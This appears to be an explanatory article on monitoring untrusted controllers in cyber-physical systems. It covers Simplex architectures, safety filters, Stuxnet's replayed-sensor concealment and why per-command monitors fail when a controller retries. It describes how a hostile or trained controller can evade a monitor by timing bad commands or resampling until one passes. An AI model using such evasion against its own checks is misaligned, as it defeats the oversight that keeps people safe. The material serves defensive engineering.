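# Monitoring untrusted controllers, sensors and hardware in cyber-physical systems

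## The control loop, the monitor and what each must trust

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that computers control using sensors and actuators. Power grids, waterworks, cars and drones are examples. Control engineers call the physical process the plant. Sensors measure the plant, a controller (ordinary software or a learned model) turns their readings into commands, and actuators such as valves, motors and brakes carry out the commands. Their actions change the plant, which changes the next readings, and the loop repeats, often many times a second and with no person involved.

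Many such systems also have a monitor, a component that observes the loop while it runs and raises an alarm or overrides a command. The monitor runs on a processor, reads sensors and compares their readings with some model of the plant. The processor, sensors and model can each be faulty or controlled by an attacker, so the value of the monitor's output depends on the extent of these faults and attacks.

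The usual notation has x for the state of the plant, meaning everything one would need to know now to predict what it does next, y for the readings and u for the command. Neither controller nor monitor ever has x itself. They have y, and have to work back from it. For a plant that behaves roughly linearly the loop fits in two lines:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + a

y = Cx + e

Here A describes how the plant evolves by itself, B how commands act on it, and C which parts of the state the sensors measure. The terms a and e are zero in a healthy system. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) uses a model of this kind for electrical grids and a municipal water network. The attacker in that paper can add any signal to the physical process (a state attack, a) or to the readings (an output attack, e). These terms can also represent an ordinary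 fault, such as a pump breaking down.

### A vehicle 50 metres from an obstacle

For example, a vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 50 m away, and its brakes can slow it by up to 5 m/s². The state x is its speed and its distance from the obstacle, y is the readings from the speedometer and range sensor, and u is the braking that the controller commands, from 0 to 5 m/s². Under full braking from speed v, the vehicle travels v²/(2×5) metres before it stops, so it needs 20²/(2×5) = 40 m and has 10 m to spare.

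A bad command, such as no braking, uses up the spare 10 m in half a second, and after that no command can prevent a collision. A distance reading that is 30 m too long also causes a collision, even if the controller works correctly. The controller starts full braking when the reading falls to 40 m, but the true distance is then only 10 m, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 17 m/s.

The safe set contains the states in which the plant violates no safety requirement. In this example, those are the states in which the vehicle has not hit the obstacle. The recoverable set is the smaller set of states from which a fallback controller can keep the plant in the safe set. The fallback is a simple, separately verified controller that takes over when the main one is overridden. If it applies full braking, the recoverable states are those with a distance of at least v²/10. A vehicle 30 m from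 the obstacle at 20 m/s is still in the safe set but has left the recoverable set. It will crash even under full braking, so a monitor that acts only when the plant leaves the safe set acts too late.

### The trusted base

The trusted base is the set of components that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. If the guarantee is that the monitor will always stop the vehicle in time, the trusted base includes the range sensor, the speedometer, the brakes, and the processor that runs the monitor. It also includes the assumed braking deceleration of 5 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the stopping distance is 50 m, which leaves no margin.

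The monitor also relies on its checks running on time. *CIPS* (2026), a paper on how long a system can safely go between checks, notes that runtime monitors typically assume instantaneous or fixed-rate sampling. If a monitor is meant to check ten times a second but slows to once a second under load, the vehicle travels 20 m between checks, twice the margin.

The list does not include the controller, which is the main advantage of putting a monitor there. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), a draft paper, uses the term "separation" for the aim of basing the safety argument on the gate that inspects commands, so that engineers can retrain or replace whatever generates the commands without redoing the argument. The draft also argues that a widely used way of certifying such gates does not achieve separation.

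A fault is an unintended departure from correct behaviour, and an attack is a deliberate one. A drifting gauge and a hijacked gauge both make e non-zero, but only the drifting one has a failure rate. If the range sensor's errors are random, engineers can measure how often they exceed 10 m and calculate the chance of a collision over a journey. The measured frequency does not predict the outcome of an attack, because the attacker chooses the size and timing of the error.

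*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a study of learned control in mobile networks, reviewed the literature on runtime assurance, an architecture that uses a monitor and a fallback to bound an unverified controller. Every guarantee it found assumed that the monitor's estimation error was either zero or random. The strongest earlier guarantee it cites, by Kaczmarek, bounds the probability of failure using the monitor's measured rates of misses, false alarms and delays. The finding applies only to runtime assurance, since control theorists had already asked how many corrupted sensors a system can tolerate while its state remains computable.

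### Five threat cases

In the mildest case, the controller issues some wrong commands, but its errors are unrelated to the monitor's weak points. Ordinary software bugs and many failures of learned controllers are of this kind. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) traces how such failures arise in vehicles and robots as information passes from sensors through neural perception to a model of the surroundings, then to planning and physical action. Each transfer can lose or distort the uncertainty attached to the information. Good benchmark scores for one of the models therefore do not establish that the whole system behaves correctly. If the vehicle's perception software classifies the obstacle as a shadow, the controller will not brake, but a monitor with true readings still computes 40 m and can hand over to the fallback.

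A controller that works against the monitor is harder to contain. An intruder may have replaced its code, or a training process may have rewarded whatever commands the monitor allowed. Its bad commands then cluster where the monitor is weakest. It might hold the vehicle at the edge of the recoverable set, or accelerate just after each check. If the monitor gets its data through the controller, the data may be false too. Testing with random errors gives little assurance here, because it is least likely to produce the failures that matter.

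In the next case, the attacker has compromised some of the sensors but not all. Suppose the radar gives a distance of 80 m and the camera gives 50 m. One of the readings is still correct, but the monitor can't determine which from these two numbers alone. How much it can infer depends on how many sensors there are, how many the attacker controls, and how physics constrains their readings relative to one another.

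If an attacker controls every sensor, the readings need not reflect the plant at all. The attacker can simulate a vehicle on an empty road and report its readings instead. If the simulated vehicle obeys the same physics and responds to the real commands, the monitor cannot detect the attack from the readings y and commands u alone, and needs other evidence.

The worst case is compromised hardware under the monitor itself. The readings are true and the program is correct, but the processor computes 20²/(2×5) as 20 instead of 40. SecurityWeek reported a related case in software, in which the security company SentinelOne found malware called fast16 that was in use by 2005 and designed to tamper with high-precision calculation software. Its driver gave it control over how a Windows machine read and wrote files, and it could patch program code according to built-in rules. An engineer who checked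 the inputs and formulas on such a machine might have found nothing wrong with either.

These cases combine in practice, because an intruder who has taken over an industrial controller often also controls the readings that pass through it.

### Detecting, identifying and staying safe

Pasqualetti and colleagues give a monitor two outputs: a yes or no on whether there is an attack, and a list of suspect components. The monitor detects an attack if it outputs yes, and identifies the attack if its list exactly matches the set of compromised components. If no monitor in a given class can detect an attack, none can identify it either, because they can't distinguish it from no attack.

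Detecting that something is wrong does not always identify the faulty sensor. If two sensors measuring the same range read 50 m and 80 m, a monitor can detect the conflict but can't tell which sensor is at fault. A third sensor that reads 50 m shows that the 80 m reading is wrong, but only if the attacker controls at most one of the three.

Keeping the plant safe is a separate goal from detecting an attack or identifying the false sensor. Suppose the vehicle has two range sensors, of which at most one can be false, and always acts on the shorter distance. At least one sensor is accurate, so the shorter reading never exceeds the true distance and the vehicle always brakes in time. This rule keeps the vehicle safe without detection or identification, but an attacker can bring it to a halt at will by reporting an obstacle 5 m ahead. Conversely, an alarm that sounds 30 m from the obstacle at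 20 m/s correctly detects the attack, but too late to prevent a crash.

The attacks a monitor can detect depend on the information it has and whether it can act on the plant. Pasqualetti and colleagues distinguish static monitors, which compare readings taken at the same moment, from dynamic monitors, which also use a model of how the plant changes over time. If both range sensors stay frozen at 50 m while the speedometer shows 20 m/s, a static monitor that compares the two distances detects no problem because they agree. A dynamic monitor detects the problem because, according to its model, the distance should have dropped by 20 m in the last second. An active monitor also injects a signal, such as a brief touch on the brakes, and checks whether the readings respond. Some attacks evade all three kinds of monitor because they produce readings that a healthy plant could also produce.

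### Stuxnet

The best-documented case of false readings concealing a damaging process is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that apparently targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) reports that its goal was to reprogram industrial controllers and hide the changes from the equipment's operators. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) shows that it contained two separate attacks, which concealed themselves in different ways.

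The older one was designed to raise the gas pressure in enrichment centrifuges. These spin uranium hexafluoride gas at close to vacuum, and higher pressure puts more stress on the rotors. At Natanz, a protection system isolated failing centrifuges by closing the valves around them and vented any excess pressure. Each of its main controllers handled up to 984 centrifuges. Stuxnet ran on these controllers, between the electrical signals and the legitimate program. It first waited about thirty days for the process to settle, according to Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5*. It then recorded the sensor inputs for 21 seconds and played the recording in a loop while it closed valves so that gas kept flowing in but could not get out. The legitimate program kept running with the recording as its input, but its commands no longer reached the valves. Control-room screens and software alarms used the same values,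 so they showed a normal process. Symantec found that the code was meant to reach five times the normal operating pressure.

Each stage of the process also had its own small pressure controller, which opened an exhaust valve when the pressure passed a threshold and should have been an independent safeguard. Langner believes, with some stated uncertainty, that Stuxnet overwrote the calibration of the pressure sensors so that these small controllers treated any pressure as normal. They were separate devices, but they accepted calibration data from the main controller, so the main controller was in their trusted base.

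The later attack, from 2009, drove the rotors from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for fifteen minutes, and about a month later slowed them drastically and sped them up again. It suspended the legitimate program, which would normally have copied fresh values into the controller's memory. Any display of rotor speed would therefore have kept showing the last value from before the attack, and because rotor speed is constant in normal operation, the old value would have looked normal. Popular accounts, including an article in Communications of the ACM, say that Stuxnet also replayed recorded rotor speeds, which Langner calls the most common technical misconception about it. The code also ordered the power supplies that set the motors' speed to switch off their warnings and safety controls, according to Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at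 the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*.

The extent of the damage Stuxnet caused is uncertain. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than its usual breakage would explain. Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation, but could not confirm that the plant used the types of power supply the code looked for. Symantec could not tell whether the pressure attack succeeded. The evidence for the concealment is much firmer because it comes from the code.

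In the pressure attack, the control program, the alarm software and the operators all relied on a single source. An additional monitor reading the same values would have received the same recording. It might have detected the same 21 seconds repeating, since real pressure readings do not repeat exactly, but a longer recording or a simulated one would remove that clue. Authentication would not have helped much either, because the infected controller was the genuine sender of the false values. Pasqualetti and colleagues note more generally that such methods do not test whether a reading is compatible with the physical process.

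The tactic is still in use. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory with six other US agencies, describes intruders who altered the programs on internet-connected industrial controllers and manipulated the data on operators' screens. At one site, the altered program kept the logic that ran the process but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. The agencies also found changes that disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so systems could enter unsafe conditions without alerting operators.

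Evidence from outside the loop is harder to falsify in this way. Langner points out that staff in the hall at Natanz could have heard the speed attack if they had taken off their ear protection, because 164 or more centrifuges slowed down and sped up again together. Three Iranian engineers later proposed a more systematic method, described in Communications of the ACM, that adds sensors to the machine itself and trains a neural network on its normal behaviour. They reported good results on a three-stage gas compressor. Sujeet Shenoi, a computer scientist at the University of Tulsa, doubted that the method would scale to thousands of centrifuges, because each machine differs slightly and wears with age, so each would need its own regularly updated model. He also asked how anyone would defend the added sensors and software against an attacker who had already compromised everything else.

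## Overriding an untrusted controller

A monitor can keep a plant safe without any information about how the controller works, provided the monitor's readings are accurate and its processor works correctly. The standard design for this is the Simplex architecture. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh et al., 1998) presented it as a way to introduce new control software while a system is running, and demonstrated it on plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing.

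In Simplex an unverified controller normally runs the plant, a fallback controller stands ready, and a switching rule in the monitor determines whose command reaches the actuators. A control cycle goes as follows:

1. The monitor reads the state of the plant, and the unverified controller outputs a command.
2. Using a model of the plant, the monitor predicts every state that this command could lead to before its next chance to intervene.
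3. If all those states lie in the recoverable set, the command goes to the actuators.
4. If any of them lies outside, the monitor discards the command and the fallback takes over.
5. When the plant is well inside the recoverable set again, the monitor may hand control back.

The safety argument is an induction over cycles. If the plant starts in the recoverable set, step 3 keeps it there while the unverified controller is in control, and the fallback can keep the plant safe starting from any state in that set. The argument holds for any commands the unverified controller sends, so it covers buggy programs, neural networks and even hostile code.

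Lui Sha, one of the architecture's inventors, calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity", also the title of his 2001 article on it. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains it with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They can still use the fast one, because a small checker can confirm that its output is in order, and the slow program takes over if the check fails or the fast program runs late. Commands to a physical plant are harder to check, since often nobody can tell whether a complex controller's command is correct. Sha instead checks the state that the command would produce. If the fallback controller could still stabilise the plant from that state, the command is safe to execute, whether or not it is a good one.

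Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its simpler secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable. Sha lists three things that engineers must verify in such a design: faults in the normal controller must not corrupt the secondary controller or the switching software (which is hard to ensure if they share a chip), the secondary controller must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the designers have planned for.

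### When the switch must come

The vehicle from the previous section needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s, but switching when the obstacle is 40 m away is too late. Suppose the brakes engage half a second after the monitor decides to switch, and the controller accelerates at 2 m/s² in the meantime. The vehicle then covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s. From that speed it needs 21²/(2×5) = 44.1 m to stop, so the monitor must decide to switch while the obstacle is still at least 54.35 m away.

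For a speed v, delay τ, acceleration p during the delay and braking deceleration b, the required distance is

vτ + ½pτ² + (v + pτ)²/(2b)

At 50 m the vehicle is still in the recoverable set, but with the delay it would hit the obstacle at about 6.6 m/s. Cutting the delay to 0.1 s reduces the required distance to 42.8 m. The value of p must be the maximum acceleration the engine can deliver, regardless of what the controller usually commands. If the engine can deliver 4 m/s², the switch must happen at least 58.9 m from the obstacle with the original delay.

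Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, proved this kind of argument at NASA with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof. Their general rule reduces the safety of the whole system to three requirements. The system must start in a safe state. Between two checks, every run under the untrusted controller must stay safe and end either with the monitor's condition still true or in a state suitable for handover. From any handover state, the fallback must preserve safety for as long as it runs. The proof assumes nothing about the untrusted controller except a bound on the speeds it can produce.

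The paper applies the rule to a drone that follows another and brakes if it gets too close. Working through the proof showed that the time between the monitor's checks needs an upper limit. However, the paper's formula for the switching distance appears to contain an error. When multiplied out, it gives a shorter distance as the time between checks grows, but a longer delay requires a longer distance.

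### Computing the recoverable set

One line of algebra gives the vehicle's recoverable set. Most plants have more variables and more complicated physics, so engineers use one of two methods or combine them.

The first uses a Lyapunov function, V(x), which is zero at the state the fallback steers towards, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the fallback moves the plant towards that state. A plant that starts with V(x) ≤ c therefore stays within that bound while the fallback is in control. If every state with V(x) ≤ c is in the safe set, those states are all recoverable. Finding V is routine for a linear plant. Let F be the matrix that describes the plant with the fallback running, so that dx/dt = Fx. Engineers choose a positive-definite matrix Q, solve FᵀP + PF = −Q for P, and take V(x) = xᵀPx. Its rate of change is then −xᵀQx, which is negative everywhere except at the target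 state.

The resulting region is an ellipsoid, and checking whether a state lies inside it takes a few multiplications. But the true recoverable set of a nonlinear plant is rarely an ellipsoid, and the largest ellipsoid that fits inside it can leave out many states from which the fallback would recover.

The second method, reachability analysis, follows the plant forward in time. The analyst takes a set of starting states, such as a small box, and computes a tube that contains every trajectory from that box under the fallback. If the tube avoids all unsafe states and ends in a region already known to be permanently safe, the whole box is recoverable. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) explains why this method also underestimates the recoverable region. No algorithm can compute reachable states exactly for every system that mixes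 continuous physics with discrete switching, so practical tools compute sets that are somewhat too large, and the excess accumulates. If an oversized tube touches an unsafe state, the analysis can't show whether the starting box is recoverable, so the analyst has to leave the box out of the recoverable set.

Maderbacher and colleagues also point out that much of the literature, old and recent, assumes a verified fallback and a correct switching rule. The guarantee holds only if those assumptions are true. Their design starts with a region proved safe before deployment and enlarges it during operation. Whenever the unverified controller issues a command that would leave the region, the fallback takes over as usual, and the software then analyses the state that the command would have led to. If it can prove that the fallback can keep the system safe from that state, it adds the state and those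 reachable from it to the region, and the monitor won't intervene there again. If it can't, it searches for a patch, a short sequence of commands that leads back into the known region. They tested the design on a simulated racing car, among other cases.

*Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (2016) combines analysis before deployment with a quick computation in each cycle. On an inverted pendulum, a standard test problem in which a controller balances a pole, the verifiable region was more than twice as large as with the earlier approach. The computation also ran on small embedded processors.

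### Checking a continuation instead of a fallback

The fallback is the component of Simplex that has to be correct, and proving it correct is often the hardest part of the project. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement. In its design, the fallback may be unverified or even wrong, because the monitor relies only on specific command sequences that it has already checked.

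The monitor always stores one sequence of commands that is permanently safe from the present state. This means that if the actuators carry out the sequence and then repeat its last command forever, the plant stays in the safe set under any disturbance the model allows. In each cycle, the unverified controller outputs a command, the fallback appends a proposed continuation, and the monitor simulates the combined sequence. If the whole sequence is permanently safe, the monitor stores it in place of the old one and sends its first command to the actuators. If it isn't, or if the check takes too long, the monitor sends the next command from the stored sequence.

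Suppose the vehicle is 60 m from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s. The controller always chooses to accelerate at 2 m/s², and a decision is made every half second. The first proposal is to accelerate for half a second, then brake fully until the vehicle stops. That needs 54.35 m, so the monitor accepts and stores it. Half a second later, the vehicle is 49.75 m from the obstacle and moving at 21 m/s. Accelerating for another half second and then braking would need 59.15 m, so the monitor rejects the new proposal and carries out the rest of the stored one, which is full braking. The vehicle stops 5.65 m short of the obstacle.

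Mehmood and colleagues prove that the plant stays safe whatever the unverified controller and the fallback output, provided that the monitor starts with a permanently safe command sequence and accepts only such sequences afterwards. The trusted base therefore consists of the monitor's checking code, the plant model and the initial sequence. A monitor could meet the safety conditions by rejecting every new sequence, so they also prove when the unverified controller keeps full control. It does so if each of its commands can be followed by a safe sequence, the fallback always finds such a sequence, and the monitor accepts every safe sequence.

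Mehmood and colleagues mainly tested Black-Box Simplex in a simulation of F-16 fighters, each with 16 state variables. The aircraft start evenly spaced on a circle and fly inwards at 807 feet per second. The unverified controller sends each one straight to the opposite side, which would make them collide in the middle. The fallback is a set of neural networks that approximate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose original lookup table took up hundreds of gigabytes. The networks give advice about only one other aircraft at a time, so in larger groups each aircraft follows the advice about its nearest neighbour. In the baseline, the networks override the unverified controller directly. In Black-Box Simplex, they only suggest continuations, which the monitor accepts if every pair of aircraft stays at least 1,500 feet apart and the sequence ends with all the aircraft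 flying nearly level and moving away from each other. In the initial safe sequence, each aircraft flies in circles.

| Aircraft | Starting circle | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90,000 ft | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 70,000 ft | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | 90,000 ft | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The usual threshold for a near mid-air collision is 500 feet, so the networks alone failed with three aircraft and with fifteen. With four, the networks kept the aircraft safe but sent them on long detours, whereas Black-Box Simplex kept them much closer to the straight lines the unverified controller had commanded. The fifteen aircraft formed something like a roundabout, although nobody had programmed them to do so.

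The half-foot margin after a 17-mile flight was possible only because the monitor's model and the simulated aircraft were identical. The check was a single simulation without wind or sensor error. To allow for those, the monitor would have to compute reachable sets, and Mehmood and colleagues consider one leading tool unlikely to handle the 240 variables of the fifteen-aircraft case. They included uncertainty in a simpler study of seven robots with 28 variables and linear dynamics, where the check took about 2 milliseconds. Computing speed may also be a constraint in the aircraft case. The laptop used in the study simulated one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time. If it simulated fifteen one after another, it could cover only about 7 seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions.

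### Safety filters and shields

Simplex replaces the controller's command entirely. A safety filter changes it as little as possible. Most filters use a control barrier function, a function h(x) that is zero or positive in the states the designer wants to stay in and negative outside them. The filter lets through only commands that satisfy

h(x(t+1)) ≥ (1−γ)h(x(t))

where x(t+1) is the state the model predicts for the next step and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If h is at least zero now, the right-hand side is at least zero, so h is at least zero at the next step too, and by induction at every later one. The choice of γ sets how fast the plant may approach the boundary. With γ = 1 it may get there in a single step, while with γ = 0.1 it may use up at most a tenth of the remaining margin per step.

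If the controller outputs u₀, the filter sends the actuators the command u that solves

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to h(x(t+1)) ≥ (1−γ)h(x(t)) and the actuator limits

When the constraints are linear in u, this is a quadratic program, which existing solvers can solve quickly and reliably. Designers often use a continuous-time version of the condition, dh/dt ≥ −αh for some positive constant α, because it is linear in u whenever commands act linearly on the plant.

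For the vehicle, a suitable choice is h = d − v²/10, where d is the distance to the obstacle and v is the speed. This makes h the distance that would be left if the vehicle braked fully to a stop. At 60 m and 20 m/s, h is 20. The controller again commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² for half a second, which would reduce h to 5.65. With γ = 1, the filter allows the command. With γ = 0.5, h must stay at 10 or above, and the nearest command that keeps it there is to hold the speed constant. With γ = 0.1, the filter brakes at about 3.9 m/s². Full braking leaves h unchanged, so there is always at least one permissible command.

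That last property depends on the choice of h. With plain distance, h = d, the filter would classify a vehicle at 30 m and 20 m/s as safe, although it is already beyond recovery. Under full braking with γ = 0.5, the condition holds for two half-second steps, but no available command satisfies it at the third. Because filters check only one step ahead, h has to account for the long-term safety that Simplex gets from the recoverable set. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) describe constructing such a function for a nonlinear plant with limited actuators as an open problem. They also warn that the guarantee no longer holds if the solver fails or finishes late. Black-Box Simplex is more robust to such failures because the monitor still has a checked sequence to fall back on.

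Shields apply the same idea to systems with a finite number of states and actions. Maderbacher and colleagues note that software can compute shields from a model and a specification, using techniques from model checking and game theory. Suppose that a robot and a forklift take turns moving on a warehouse grid. The software first marks every collision as lost. It then marks every position from which the forklift could force a lost position whatever the robot does, and repeats this step until there is nothing new to mark. The unmarked positions correspond to the recoverable set, and the shield blocks any robot move that could lead out of them. With two vehicles on a 20 by 20 grid, the software must examine 160,000 combined positions, and a third vehicle raises the number to 64 million.

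### Conservatism, chattering and computation

All these designs sometimes override a controller that would have done no harm. The vehicle's monitor has to assume that the controller will accelerate until the last moment, so it intervenes at 54.35 m even if the controller was about to brake at 50 m. Undersized recoverable sets cause more of these unnecessary overrides. If a monitor intervenes too often, the system loses the performance that the engineers wanted from the complex controller.

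Chattering is rapid alternation between overriding the controller and releasing it. It occurs when the plant is near a boundary and small fluctuations in its state switch the safety constraint on and off, which wears out actuators and makes motion jerky. Jäger and colleagues regard it as a particular weakness of safety filters. Simplex can also chatter if it returns control as soon as the plant is back inside the boundary, so the usual remedy is to wait until the plant is some way inside. Another approach blends the two controllers' commands, giving the fallback more weight as danger grows. Blending keeps the commands smooth but can make them cancel out. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the averaged command steers straight into it.

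Computation grows steeply with the number of variables. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 cells for the vehicle's speed and distance, and 10³² for a single F-16. Methods that track boxes or other simple shapes avoid the grid, but the shapes fit curved sets of states badly, so these methods are faster but more conservative. A guarantee also requires the check to finish on time in every case. *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* describes a reachability algorithm with a guaranteed limit on its running time. The lowest limit on a small Infineon microprocessor was 32.861 milliseconds, about two thirds of the time between commands for a robot that receives twenty a second.

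### Several fallbacks on a real robot

Jäger and colleagues tried to reduce conservatism without heavy computation during operation. They did the reachability analysis in advance and gave the monitor more than one fallback. Their plant is a wheeled parcel-delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its planned path. They first compute a Lyapunov-style ellipsoid in which a fallback is certain to settle. Then they divide the surrounding states into cells, and keep each cell from which every trajectory stays within the limit and enters the ellipsoid. They do this separately for different path curvatures, so that during operation the monitor only has to consider the curvatures just ahead. The analysis took about 100 minutes per fallback on a laptop, with only two state variables.

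The monitor can switch to either of two fallbacks, chosen from 24 analysed settings of a standard path-following controller. One drives at 1 m/s and can recover from a wider range of states, while the other drives at 1.5 m/s and generally recovers faster. The monitor lets a command through if at least one fallback could recover from the predicted state. After switching to one fallback, it may change to the other if that speeds up the recovery.

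In an idealised simulation, where the robot obeyed exactly the equations used in the analysis, the researchers reversed the controller's steering for three seconds in each of 1,000 runs per fallback arrangement. The robot never strayed more than 1 m from the path. With both fallbacks available, the monitor intervened at an average deviation of 0.439 m, compared with 0.406 m with the slower fallback alone and 0.392 m with the faster one. Having both fallbacks thus gave the untrusted controller only about 8 per cent more room to deviate than the better single fallback.

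These runs needed a prediction only one control period ahead, or 0.05 s. That was far too short in a second simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, where the robot strayed up to 3.3 m from the path. The researchers lengthened the prediction by trial until the violations stopped, which happened at ten periods, and then repeated the test on the physical robot. These are the totals for the robot on circular paths of three curvatures, with either fallback alone and with both:

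| Prediction horizon | Interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

All three violations at 0.5 s occurred with both fallbacks available, when the monitor switched directly to the faster one during a recovery. The feature meant to widen the operating range therefore failed at the horizon the simulator had recommended. According to the abstract, the architecture maintains safety under fault injection, but on the physical robot this was true only at the longest horizon. Even seventy interventions without a violation are compatible with a true failure rate of about 4 per cent, if they are treated as independent trials.

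In the last test, a neural network trained to imitate a human driver drove the robot on an urban track, with a horizon of 0.6 s. Over three runs the robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path, and the monitor intervened about once per run, for roughly a second at most. Jäger and colleagues excluded interventions at the very start and end of the track, which they attributed to discontinuities in the path. The monitor's computation took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst over more than 80,000 cycles, well within the control period of 50 ms. The team suggests including wheel slip and actuator delay in the advance analysis, so that a proved bound could replace the tuned horizon.

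### The true state and a correct model

All the classical guarantees in this section assume that the monitor knows the plant's true state and that its model correctly describes how the plant will respond. The robot's violations trace back to this assumption. Without it, neither the induction behind Simplex nor the barrier condition holds. On a wet road where the vehicle can brake at only 4 m/s², for example, it needs 55.1 m to stop from 21 m/s. A monitor that switches at 54.35 m, as calculated, leaves it 44.1 m in which to brake, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 9.4 m/s. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that physical failures can change the plant's dynamics so much that the original Simplex design no longer works, and they propose a version that handles simultaneous software and physical failures.

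Engineers can allow for errors whose maximum size is known. If the braking is never weaker than 4 m/s² and the range reading is never more than 2 m too long, they can calculate with both worst cases and switch at 67.4 m, though this causes more unnecessary interventions. Mehmood and colleagues similarly used a fixed limit on the error in each position and velocity for their seven robots. Such limits are harder to justify when a neural network estimates the state from camera images, which may be the case in the systems with large learned models for which Zheng and colleagues propose Simplex.

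An attacker who controls the range sensor can falsify its readings by any amount, and a reading 10 m too long is enough to make the monitor switch too late to prevent a crash.

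## When a safety guarantee holds for any controller

Simplex and barrier-function filters keep a plant safe whatever the controller commands, provided the monitor has the true state and a correct model. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of these methods, points out that engineers can then design the controller for performance alone.

Current systems complicate this because many learned controllers generate several candidate commands and pick one, and many monitors evaluate commands with statistical tests that are sometimes wrong. A draft preprint from September 2026, cited in the first section for the term "separation", is about when the safety argument can still rest on the monitor alone. Nobody seems to have published an independent check of the draft or a reply to it, but its main proofs are short enough to check by hand.

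### Why testing one command at a time fails

Suppose a monitor tests each proposed command separately and wrongly admits 5% of the unsafe ones. If the controller can try again after each refusal, and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of k unsafe commands gets through is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 40% for 10 tries and 92% for 50.

The risk is higher than with independent errors if the monitor admits each unsafe command on a different 5% of occasions. The chances then add up, so a controller that tries 20 unsafe commands is certain to get one admitted. The last column of the table gives the chance of admitting an unsafe command for a monitor that certifies a set of commands at once, with a 5% chance that the set contains anything unsafe.

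| Unsafe commands tried | Separate tests, independent errors | Separate tests, errors that never coincide | One certified set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 100% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 100% | 5% |

This can happen even when the controller isn't hostile. A robot that samples 50 movements and executes the first one the monitor allows is running the same search. So is a robot that executes the movement with the best safety score, because the best of 50 scores is often one inflated by an error.

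A stricter test helps only up to a point. To keep the chance of admitting any unsafe command at 5% over 50 independent tries, the monitor may wrongly admit only about 0.1% of unsafe commands. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), a paper on software agents that improve themselves unattended, calculates that engineers need about 59 tests without a false admission to claim a rate of 5% or less. By the same arithmetic, they need about 3,000 to claim 0.1%. If the controller has unlimited tries, any rate above zero will eventually push the overall chance past 5%.

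An average error rate can also hide how poorly a monitor distinguishes between commands. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) simulated robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. At each decision the model sampled 16 candidate movements, and learned critics predicted which of them would break a safety rule, for example by knocking an object aside. Bolla measured how often a critic gave an unsafe case a higher danger score than a safe one, where guessing would give 50%. Across all situations, the critics that saw the movement scored 78 to 86%, but a critic that saw only the situation also reached 86%. When Bolla compared the 16 movements within one situation, the critics that saw the movement scored only 55 to 56%. They had learned which situations were dangerous but almost nothing about which movement to avoid,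 so they would offer little protection against a controller that searches for unsafe movements they fail to flag.

### Certifying a set of commands

The draft's fix is to have the monitor compute a set of safe commands and let the controller choose freely among them. A command is safe here if it cannot take the plant out of the recoverable set.

Suppose the vehicle from the earlier example is travelling at 20 m/s, with half a second between decisions. The range sensor reads 52 m. If that reading is at most 2 m too long, the obstacle is at least 50 m away. At constant speed the vehicle covers 10 m before the next decision, which leaves exactly the 40 m it needs to stop. Any acceleration would leave too little, so the certified set runs from full braking to constant speed. The monitor refuses every command to accelerate, however many the controller proposes. The guarantee fails only if the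 range reading is more than 2 m too long, and the probability of that does not depend on how many commands the controller tries.

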